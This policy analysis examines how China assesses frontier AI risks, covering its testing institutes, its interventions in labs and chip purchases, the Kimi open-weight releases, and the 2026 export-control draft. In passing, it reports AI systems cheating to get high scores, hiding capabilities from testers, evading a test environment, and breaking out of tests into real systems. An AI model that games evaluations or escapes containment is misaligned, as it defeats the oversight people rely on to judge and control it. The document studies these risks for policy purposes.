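As a network, CnAISDA lets Beijing take part in international meetings without choosing which institute should lead at home. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain that international role. The founders seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and several have warned about them for years. They may have more influence through their personal connections than through CnAISDA.

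Some of its members, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, do test models. Their tests range from checking whether a model harms China's national image to checking whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Because the tests cover such different things, a claim that a model has "passed a safety evaluation" is also hard to interpret without knowing what the questions were.

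Access to models is a bigger problem than the number of institutes. An institute needs the lab's cooperation or the CAC's help to test a model before release. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with the leading labs, but Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with labs as their American counterparts do. One of these institutes may be among the unnamed organisations that reportedly test chatbots for the CAC before launch, but nobody has announced this.

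Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Guardrails are the most basic part of an AI safety test. If the regulator's own technical centre thinks routine testing of them is still missing, it is unlikely to have a mature programme for the much harder work of testing for biological risks. CAICT's safety governance report of January 2026 also described defences as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult.

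MIIT added its own safety benchmark in July 2026. A common set of tests would make models easier to compare, but MIIT also promotes the companies whose models would be tested. It has regulated cars firmly despite a similar conflict of interest, but there it had clear legal powers and was responding to three deaths.

### What the tests have found

CAICT's best-documented test of a frontier risk covered coding models, which can write malware as well as ordinary software. CAICT tested 15 open-source models and found that most didn't have enough safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The result is significant coming from an academy under the ministry that promotes the industry, but it doesn't seem to have led to the withdrawal of any model.

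Shanghai AI Laboratory has the broadest published method. With Concordia AI, it proposed two kinds of limit for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to a specific threat, and a red line marks an unacceptable outcome. In 2025 the laboratory tested leading models for seven risks: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication and collusion between models. It found no model beyond a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. These results predate the much more capable models that Chinese labs released in 2026.

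Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is more up to date. For each kind of risk, it combines how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work into a risk index. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Three months later, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

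The two findings are compatible, because the index still rises if capabilities grow faster than safeguards improve. If the new version has harder or more realistic tests, they could also explain some of the later increase, unless Concordia AI rescored the older models on the same tests.

An index like this can rise so quickly if it combines two measures that are both increasing. Suppose it multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A model that scores 40 and answers 10 per cent of them has a risk index of 4. If its successor scores 60 and answers 20 per cent, the index triples to 12, although capability rose by only half.

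The same example shows why a good score is less reassuring for an open-weight model. If someone trains away the successor's refusals, the model will answer nearly every request, and its index will rise from 12 to almost 60. To learn how dangerous the model would be after publication, a regulator should therefore test a copy without its safeguards, which takes more skill than questioning the normal version.

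All these tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. The testers may not find the best way to use the model, or the model may hide what it can do, as TC260 now warns. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If a model writes working malware in a test, it certainly has that ability, but if it fails, a more skilled user might still get it to do so.

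### What the labs do themselves

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by the AIIA. They promised measures such as red teaming, protecting data and infrastructure, and being more open about their safety work. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CAICT, CnAISDA and others presented an expanded version that added commitments to prevent frontier risks and cooperate more internationally. CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosures and tests, according to the technology news site ITHome.

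This gives an outside body some reason to check on the labs, but it doesn't give CAICT a right to see anything. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment. CAICT's director also leads the AIIA's secretariat, so the same person helps run an industry association and an institute that tests its members. This connection may get CAICT better access than an independent tester would have, but it also gives CAICT a reason not to publish harsh results about a particular company.

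A lab's safety promises are more useful when it says in advance what would make it stop. Several American labs publish frontier safety policies, in which they describe the capabilities they consider too dangerous and what they would do if a model had them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published safety framework at three of the companies it compared. These were almost certainly Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because the American companies in the comparison had all published one. A Chinese lab may have an internal policy, but outsiders can't check whether the lab follows it.

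A published policy can also be weak. One company in the same comparison set itself a limit of answering one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. That limit is as lenient as China's chatbot standard, and an attacker who kept asking would soon get an answer.

Chinese labs have nevertheless done more about safety in the past two years. Alibaba has published a report on its alignment work, red teaming and content screening. According to Concordia AI, by October 2026 ByteDance had a new safety department and DeepSeek had described how it deals with agents that cheat to get a high score without doing the task. Moonshot has limited the hacking capabilities of its Kimi model. To judge how much power ByteDance's department has, we would need to know whether it can delay a launch and whether it reports to the managers responsible for that launch.

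### Using powers that already exist

The government may not need an AI law to make labs test for dangerous capabilities. The speaker in *AI Policy in China* pointed out that if regulators became worried about bioweapons, they could ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessments they already submit to the registry. In 2025, researchers proposed going further by requiring Chinese labs to have frontier safety policies.

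The legal case for assessing dangerous capabilities under existing powers is fairly strong. The generative AI rules already require a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could ask for test results on malware and pathogens without waiting for the national legislature, which might take years to act.

But a requirement based on these rules would share their gaps, such as the exemption for models that a lab uses only in its own research. To learn about a dangerous model during training, the government would need a new rule or another basis for its request, such as national security.

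Self-assessment would also be a weak safeguard by itself, since the lab has a reason to choose easy tests. Framework 3.0 combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television, as CNR reported. For frontier models, this could mean that the lab runs the full set of tests, an institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory repeats the most important ones, and the CAC occasionally sends its own testers without notice. Most of the necessary organisations already exist, but for now the framework only recommends such checks.

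### The expertise-authority gap

The people who know most about testing models often have no power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power lack the skills to do the testing. Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap. In China, the expertise is at institutions such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the authority belongs to agencies including the CAC and the security ministries.

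The ties between the two groups matter as much as either group's skills. To test whether a model gives real help with a weapon, a tester needs someone who knows the correct answer, which may be secret. Asia Society found that Chinese technical institutes don't appear to have close enough ties with biosecurity experts, or with the police's cybersecurity channels, to test models under classified conditions. Without such ties, they must rely on public or substitute questions. A model could do badly on these and still be able to provide dangerous information, or do well by repeating textbook knowledge that gives an attacker no real help.

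A warning from the CAC would probably get attention. The agency answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, one of China's seven top leaders and Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position, and Asia Society expects the agency's threat assessments to reach top leaders quickly. The Party connections that give the CAC influence also tie it to content control, since its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Researchers at an institute in Shanghai might understand a biological risk much better, but they would first have to persuade an agency whose main concern is content control.

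The United States has a similar gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access to their models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI can't block a release. Politics has also disrupted the center's work. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new leader after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

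An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release. These tests are also voluntary. American agencies have an important lead in testing models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons specialists at the Department of Energy, who can recognize such knowledge, have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment since April 2024, and the results have helped Anthropic develop filters.

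In mid-2026 the American government therefore had more expertise and access than China's, but less power to make a private company wait. If China gave its testers the access that CAISI has, it could have a working system fairly soon, because the CAC already routinely delays chatbots. Giving the CAC the necessary expertise would be much harder if the best testers preferred to stay at universities and labs, or if the agency was unwilling to let outsiders influence its decisions.

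Asia Society focuses on agencies' formal roles, which can make a system look more divided than it is. Officials and scientists in Beijing may talk constantly, even if no organizational chart shows it. But informal contact works best when everyone agrees. If a scientist thinks a model is dangerous and a ministry wants it released, someone needs clear authority to decide.

### Real oversight or signalling

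Several signs suggest that Beijing has become serious about frontier risk. Each version of TC260's framework is more specific than the last, and the newest describes failures that had only recently occurred. In 2025 the Politburo held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018, and Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that humans should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In September 2026 the CAC drew attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, which suggests that it wrote the framework mainly for Chinese officials and companies rather than for foreign diplomats.

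Sceptics point out that little of this is compulsory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the government was once enthusiastic about new AI rules but has become more cautious. Scholars still debate such rules intensely, but their debates have limited influence on policy. On this view, annual updates to a voluntary framework let the CAC keep its leading position without having to pass binding rules. Version 3.0 of the framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the security risks of AI.

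Beijing's foreign policy can support either view. On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 warned about self-improving AI, a foreign ministry spokesman sharply criticised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that China accepts the risks but wants an equal part in writing the standards. That would explain why the government published a warning and rejected an American one on the same day. The position would also suit a government that wanted to appear responsible without slowing its own labs.

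CAICT's priorities are some of the best evidence for the sceptics. According to Concordia AI, a comprehensive AI safety report that CAICT published around the end of 2025 acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. CAICT is one of the main institutes that would have to test for this risk. A national arms control paper from the same period covered AI and dual-use chemicals but left out biological and cyber misuse.

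The ranking is reasonable if regulators can safely return to the problem later, but a low probability alone doesn't justify a low priority. Suppose a type of fraud has a 50 per cent chance each year of causing 1,000 units of damage, while loss of control has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing 10 million. The expected damage is 500 units from the fraud and 10,000 from loss of control, though nobody knows the real numbers. CAICT also wrote its report before the incidents in which models broke out of tests and into real systems, so it might rank the risk higher today.

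On balance, China's work on assessing frontier risks looks real. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners wouldn't need to have its experts test 15 coding models and publish an unflattering result, or to let a CAC official complain on state media about missing tests. The evidence that China is prepared to act on such results is much weaker, because it hasn't made any dangerous-capability test compulsory or named an agency to decide what happens when a model fails one.

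The new arrangements with Washington could force China to decide at least part of this. Lee reports that after Xi's visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents. Someone in Beijing will have to judge whether an incident at a Chinese lab is serious enough to report to the Americans, and will need the lab to hand over the evidence quickly.

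## Central control over labs, exports and open-weight releases

Beijing has never publicly stopped a model because of a dangerous capability, but it has intervened forcefully in AI companies when it thought that technology or talent might come under American control. These cases show how much power the central government has over a lab once it treats an issue as a matter of national security.

### Takeovers, travel and chips

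Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than US$2 billion. The Ministry of Commerce began reviewing in January 2026 whether the deal complied with Chinese trade and investment law. In March, officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing and then told them not to leave the country, according to the Financial Times. On 27 April the NDRC, which runs the office that reviews foreign investment, prohibited the takeover and ordered the parties to cancel it.

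That took about four months, and Meta had already begun to absorb Manus. Meta said the deal was lawful. Beijing had little direct leverage over Meta, which is based in California, but it had leverage over Manus's founders. The case is strong evidence of Beijing's authority, but it is weak evidence about its capacity to regulate frontier safety, since Manus built its agent on other companies' models and the dispute was about who would own the company.

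Officials also restrict travel informally. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to that month's AI summit in Paris. Because officials didn't publish the advice, outsiders can't tell how many people followed it. It may hinder safety work, since researchers who stay at home miss meetings with foreign colleagues who study the same risks.

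The CAC led the intervention over chips. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. By mid-September the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, the Financial Times reported. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands and told their suppliers to stop. In January 2026 Beijing loosened its restrictions, allowing several large companies to buy some of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips.

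The labs complied quickly even though they badly wanted the chips. But officials were better at controlling the buyers than at judging the chips. According to the Financial Times, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025. The training kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

In each of these cases, officials could easily see what they wanted to stop, because a takeover, a trip abroad or an order for 20,000 chips leaves a record that a non-specialist can understand. But they cannot tell whether a model is able to break into a power company's network until someone tests it for that ability.

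### Why Beijing has supported open weights

The Chinese government encourages labs to publish their models' weights, which seems at odds with its desire for control. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains this mainly by China's shortage of computing power. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing a model's weights lets developers everywhere help improve it and lets Chinese chip makers adapt their hardware to it.

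Open weights also suit Beijing's idea of security. A ministry, bank or military unit with its own copy of a model can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Free models also help China build goodwill abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a new Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, and Xi Jinping repeated China's commitment to open-source AI.

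An official who wanted to hold back an open model would therefore be opposing several national policies. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warns that the state's support is not guaranteed to continue.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech at the conference, and promised to publish the weights later that month. On 23 July the British and American governments' testing institutes published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

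Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in the assessment, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the best American models. But Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, read the same assessment as placing K3 only about six months behind the American frontier. Even a model far behind its rivals can be more capable than anything criminals could previously download. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that K3 had evaded a test environment.

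Moonshot published the full weights of K3 on 27 July. No Chinese authority is known to have reviewed the model for dangerous capabilities before then. The CAC may have reviewed it privately or relied on an earlier filing for the Kimi chatbot, but the standard for those filings does not require tests for cyberattack or weapons capabilities. Officials in Beijing could have read the foreign assessment of K3's capabilities, which came out four days before the weights.

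Only 11 days passed between announcement and publication, while a chatbot filing usually takes two to five months. The CAC designed the filing procedure for public services in China, not for a lab that uploads files to an American website.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that few actors have enough computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and that the only country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument is fairly strong for hostile governments but weaker for criminals, who can rent servers or use a company that hosts the model. It also depends on these abilities continuing to require expensive hardware, and a model that needs a rack of servers today may have a smaller successor with the same abilities in a year or two.

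### From the July talks to the October rules

Before K3 appeared, Chinese officials were already discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks to June 2026, with the Ministry of Commerce in the lead and the NDRC also involved. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

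The resulting proposal was milder. In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the rest are in biotechnology and solar power. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, while a restricted one needs a licence.

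The proposed prohibitions include technology for using AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it, which helps the code avoid detection. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Defenders use such tools to find and repair flaws, so a complete ban would have been hard to justify. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also explained how the controls would apply to the ways in which AI companies do business abroad:

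| Activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use of technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a restricted AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installing a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Within the controls |
| Foreign access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
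| Lightweight versions that run on a user's device | Outside the controls |

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The ministry reasons that no technology leaves China when a foreigner merely uses it.

Weights already published are therefore exempt, while a new release may need a licence, which the ministry expects to grant almost as soon as the lab applies. It is less clear what happens when the two lists overlap. A model very good at programming can usually write malware too, and the spokesperson didn't explain when such a model would count as prohibited technology. A strict official could use the prohibition to stop a frontier release, while a lenient one could apply it only to specialised hacking tools.

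One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. Exports include licensing the technologies for use abroad, selling the intellectual property, and any deal that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The rule on foreign control would cover a future case like Manus before the sale, although the ministry could already have used other laws.

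DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days, according to a state television account cited in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration also covered some models it hadn't released yet. The speed shows that leading labs obey a new central rule and that the ministry can process their forms quickly.

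The registration form mainly covers the exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and value of the deal. The published list of questions doesn't include test results, so registration shouldn't be treated as a safety review. The questions suit a licence to a company in Singapore, but they don't fit an open-weight release very well, because anyone can receive the model. Companies also decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, so a lab that underestimates its model, or pretends to, might never register it.

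### What the companies wanted

The spokesperson said the ministry had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, but didn't say what they had objected to. Their commercial interests are clearer. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a 2025 interview that open models had made the company better known and helped it sell other services. Li argued that without openness, American customers "just don't accept your API". Keeping the best models in China would have damaged that business and the labs' growing income from abroad.

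The October draft protects nearly all of it. This suggests that the companies had some influence, though Xi's public support for open-source AI between the July talks and the draft could explain the change equally well. Smaller firms may even benefit. The founder of one start-up told Cailian Press (财联社) that companies had previously had to guess what was allowed, so many had been cautious about expanding abroad.

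### Safety or keeping technology at home

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. Hacking tools are a real frontier risk, and the ban on exporting the most aggressive kind is China's clearest legal measure against such a risk so far.

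Most of the draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China than as a way to prevent misuse. It doesn't cover foreign criminals who misuse a Chinese model through an API, because the model stays on Chinese servers. It also doesn't cover misuse inside China. The controls on computing clusters would do little to stop misuse, but they would stop a rival from learning how to connect thousands of chips efficiently. The ministry also put AI in the same announcement as solar cells, an industry China dominates and wants to keep dominating.

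In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum on the conference that it was unclear whether the talks came from worries about unsafe AI or about leaking know-how. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly argued that Beijing and Washington were both disputing who could have models and paying too little attention to what the models could do. The October draft mostly supports this criticism, with malicious code as the main exception.

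### A tiered system for open models

Some Chinese legal scholars want rules that depend more directly on how sensitive a model is. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

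Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's proposal is the closest to frontier safety because it restricts models based on what they can do. But if read literally, the vulnerability criterion would bar developers from publishing the weights of almost every good programming model, including ones that help defenders. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to attack a well-protected network without human help.

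Cheung and Wang describe Beijing as converging on tiered governance. In late July a commentary account run by state television explained the idea to a national audience, which suggests official interest. But by their own account, scholars and state media were still discussing it, and nobody had put it into legislation. The October draft has tiers of a kind, in that it prohibits some technologies, restricts others and leaves most alone. However, it sorts them by their names in a catalogue, whereas a system based on capability would need an institute to test each model before the lab published it.

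### What Z.ai and Moonshot chose

Labs can limit the risk of an open release without waiting for the government. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A staged release gives the lab time to see how people misuse the model while it runs on the lab's own servers, where the lab can still block users or withdraw the service. How much this helps depends on how long the lab waits and whether it would actually cancel publication.

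When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems by leaving cyberattack material out of its training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for K3.

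Moonshot gave up some of K3.1 Pro's performance for safety by leaving material out of its training, which few labs do so openly. This cancelled only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3, which was 48 points and would otherwise have been 57.5. One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), so the omission wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned. General programming skill also carries over to hacking.

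Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed the hardest network. This result is a better guide to the remaining danger than the fall from 90.5 to 81 per cent, because it compares the published model with one that attackers can't download.

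There is no direct evidence that the state pressed either lab to act. The timing is suggestive in Moonshot's case, since it announced its change eight days after the ministry proposed banning exports of malicious-code technology. But the company must have made decisions about training data before then. It wasn't among the three companies named in reports of the summer talks, though it surely heard about the talks. It also had other reasons to be careful, including its foreign customers and the alarm that K3 had caused in Washington. The case that the state pressed Z.ai is slightly stronger because Z.ai took part in the talks, but a lab may also release a model in stages so that it can sell access before giving the model away.

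Some Chinese companies keep models closed for commercial reasons. ByteDance doesn't publish the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba offers Qwen 3 Max only to paying API customers. If more labs do the same in 2027, it won't necessarily mean that Beijing ordered it.

### Will Beijing crack down?

Many observers expect the government to restrict open models eventually. Uren argues that people will use them for all sorts of hacking, some of which will embarrass the Communist Party, and that the Party won't accept the political risk. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that Xi's July speech would most likely lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* didn't doubt that the government could change course if it encountered something much scarier than K3.

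Webster (2026) is more cautious in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* He notes that observers have speculated since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that Beijing would force its labs to close their models, yet the open releases have continued. The prediction is hard to disprove because it has no date, so its supporters can explain each new release by saying that models aren't dangerous enough yet.

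The prediction could be tested more fairly in autumn 2026. In July the ChinaTalk speaker had described Kimi as still "pre-Mythos", meaning it couldn't match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models. K3.1 Pro has since matched one of them on the British tests, and the state let Moonshot publish it while new export rules were being prepared. This is good evidence for Webster's caution, but it isn't conclusive, because the weights have been public for only about a month and no major attack on China has followed.

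The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what Beijing could do and the other is about what it is likely to do. The Manus decision and the chip instructions leave little doubt that it could stop a lab within days if its leaders agreed, as it stopped Ant Group's share sale in 2020, but they don't show what would make the leaders agree. Supporting open models has brought China customers, prestige and diplomatic influence, while the damage from misuse has so far been limited or has fallen on other countries. A serious attack on a Chinese hospital system would probably change the leaders' position faster than foreign test results would.

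### When to use the power

Suppose Chinese labs publish 100 significant models a year and two of them are too dangerous to release. A regulator with no way to tell them apart has to stop all 100 or allow the two dangerous ones. A mediocre test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones will flag about 11 models a year, of which only one or two are dangerous. After several false alarms, the labs and the ministries that support them will have a good argument for ignoring the next one. If a better test wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the safe models, nearly half of the flagged models will be dangerous, and a decision to stop one will be much easier to defend.

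More authority wouldn't help much. In this hypothetical example, the government can already stop all 100 models, but it needs testers who can tell it which two to stop.

Beijing gets some early warning from American models. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber attacks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Chinese officials can therefore expect a Chinese lab to publish something similar to today's strongest American models within about half a year. That is enough time to prepare tests, warn banks and power companies, and agree on who makes the decision. But officials can't tell from the gap whether a particular Chinese model will be the one that reaches the threshold, and they get no such warning of dangers that a Chinese lab is the first to create.

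A decision to restrict a model has little effect once the lab has published its weights. The state can order the lab to delete the files, punish its managers or take over the company, but every copy that people have downloaded will still work. Developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by early 2026, many of them outside China. The lab can release a safer version, but the people most likely to cause harm have no reason to switch to it. The government had 11 days between the announcement of K3 and its upload. By comparison, it took about four months to decide on Manus, and about the same to turn its first talks on export controls into a draft.
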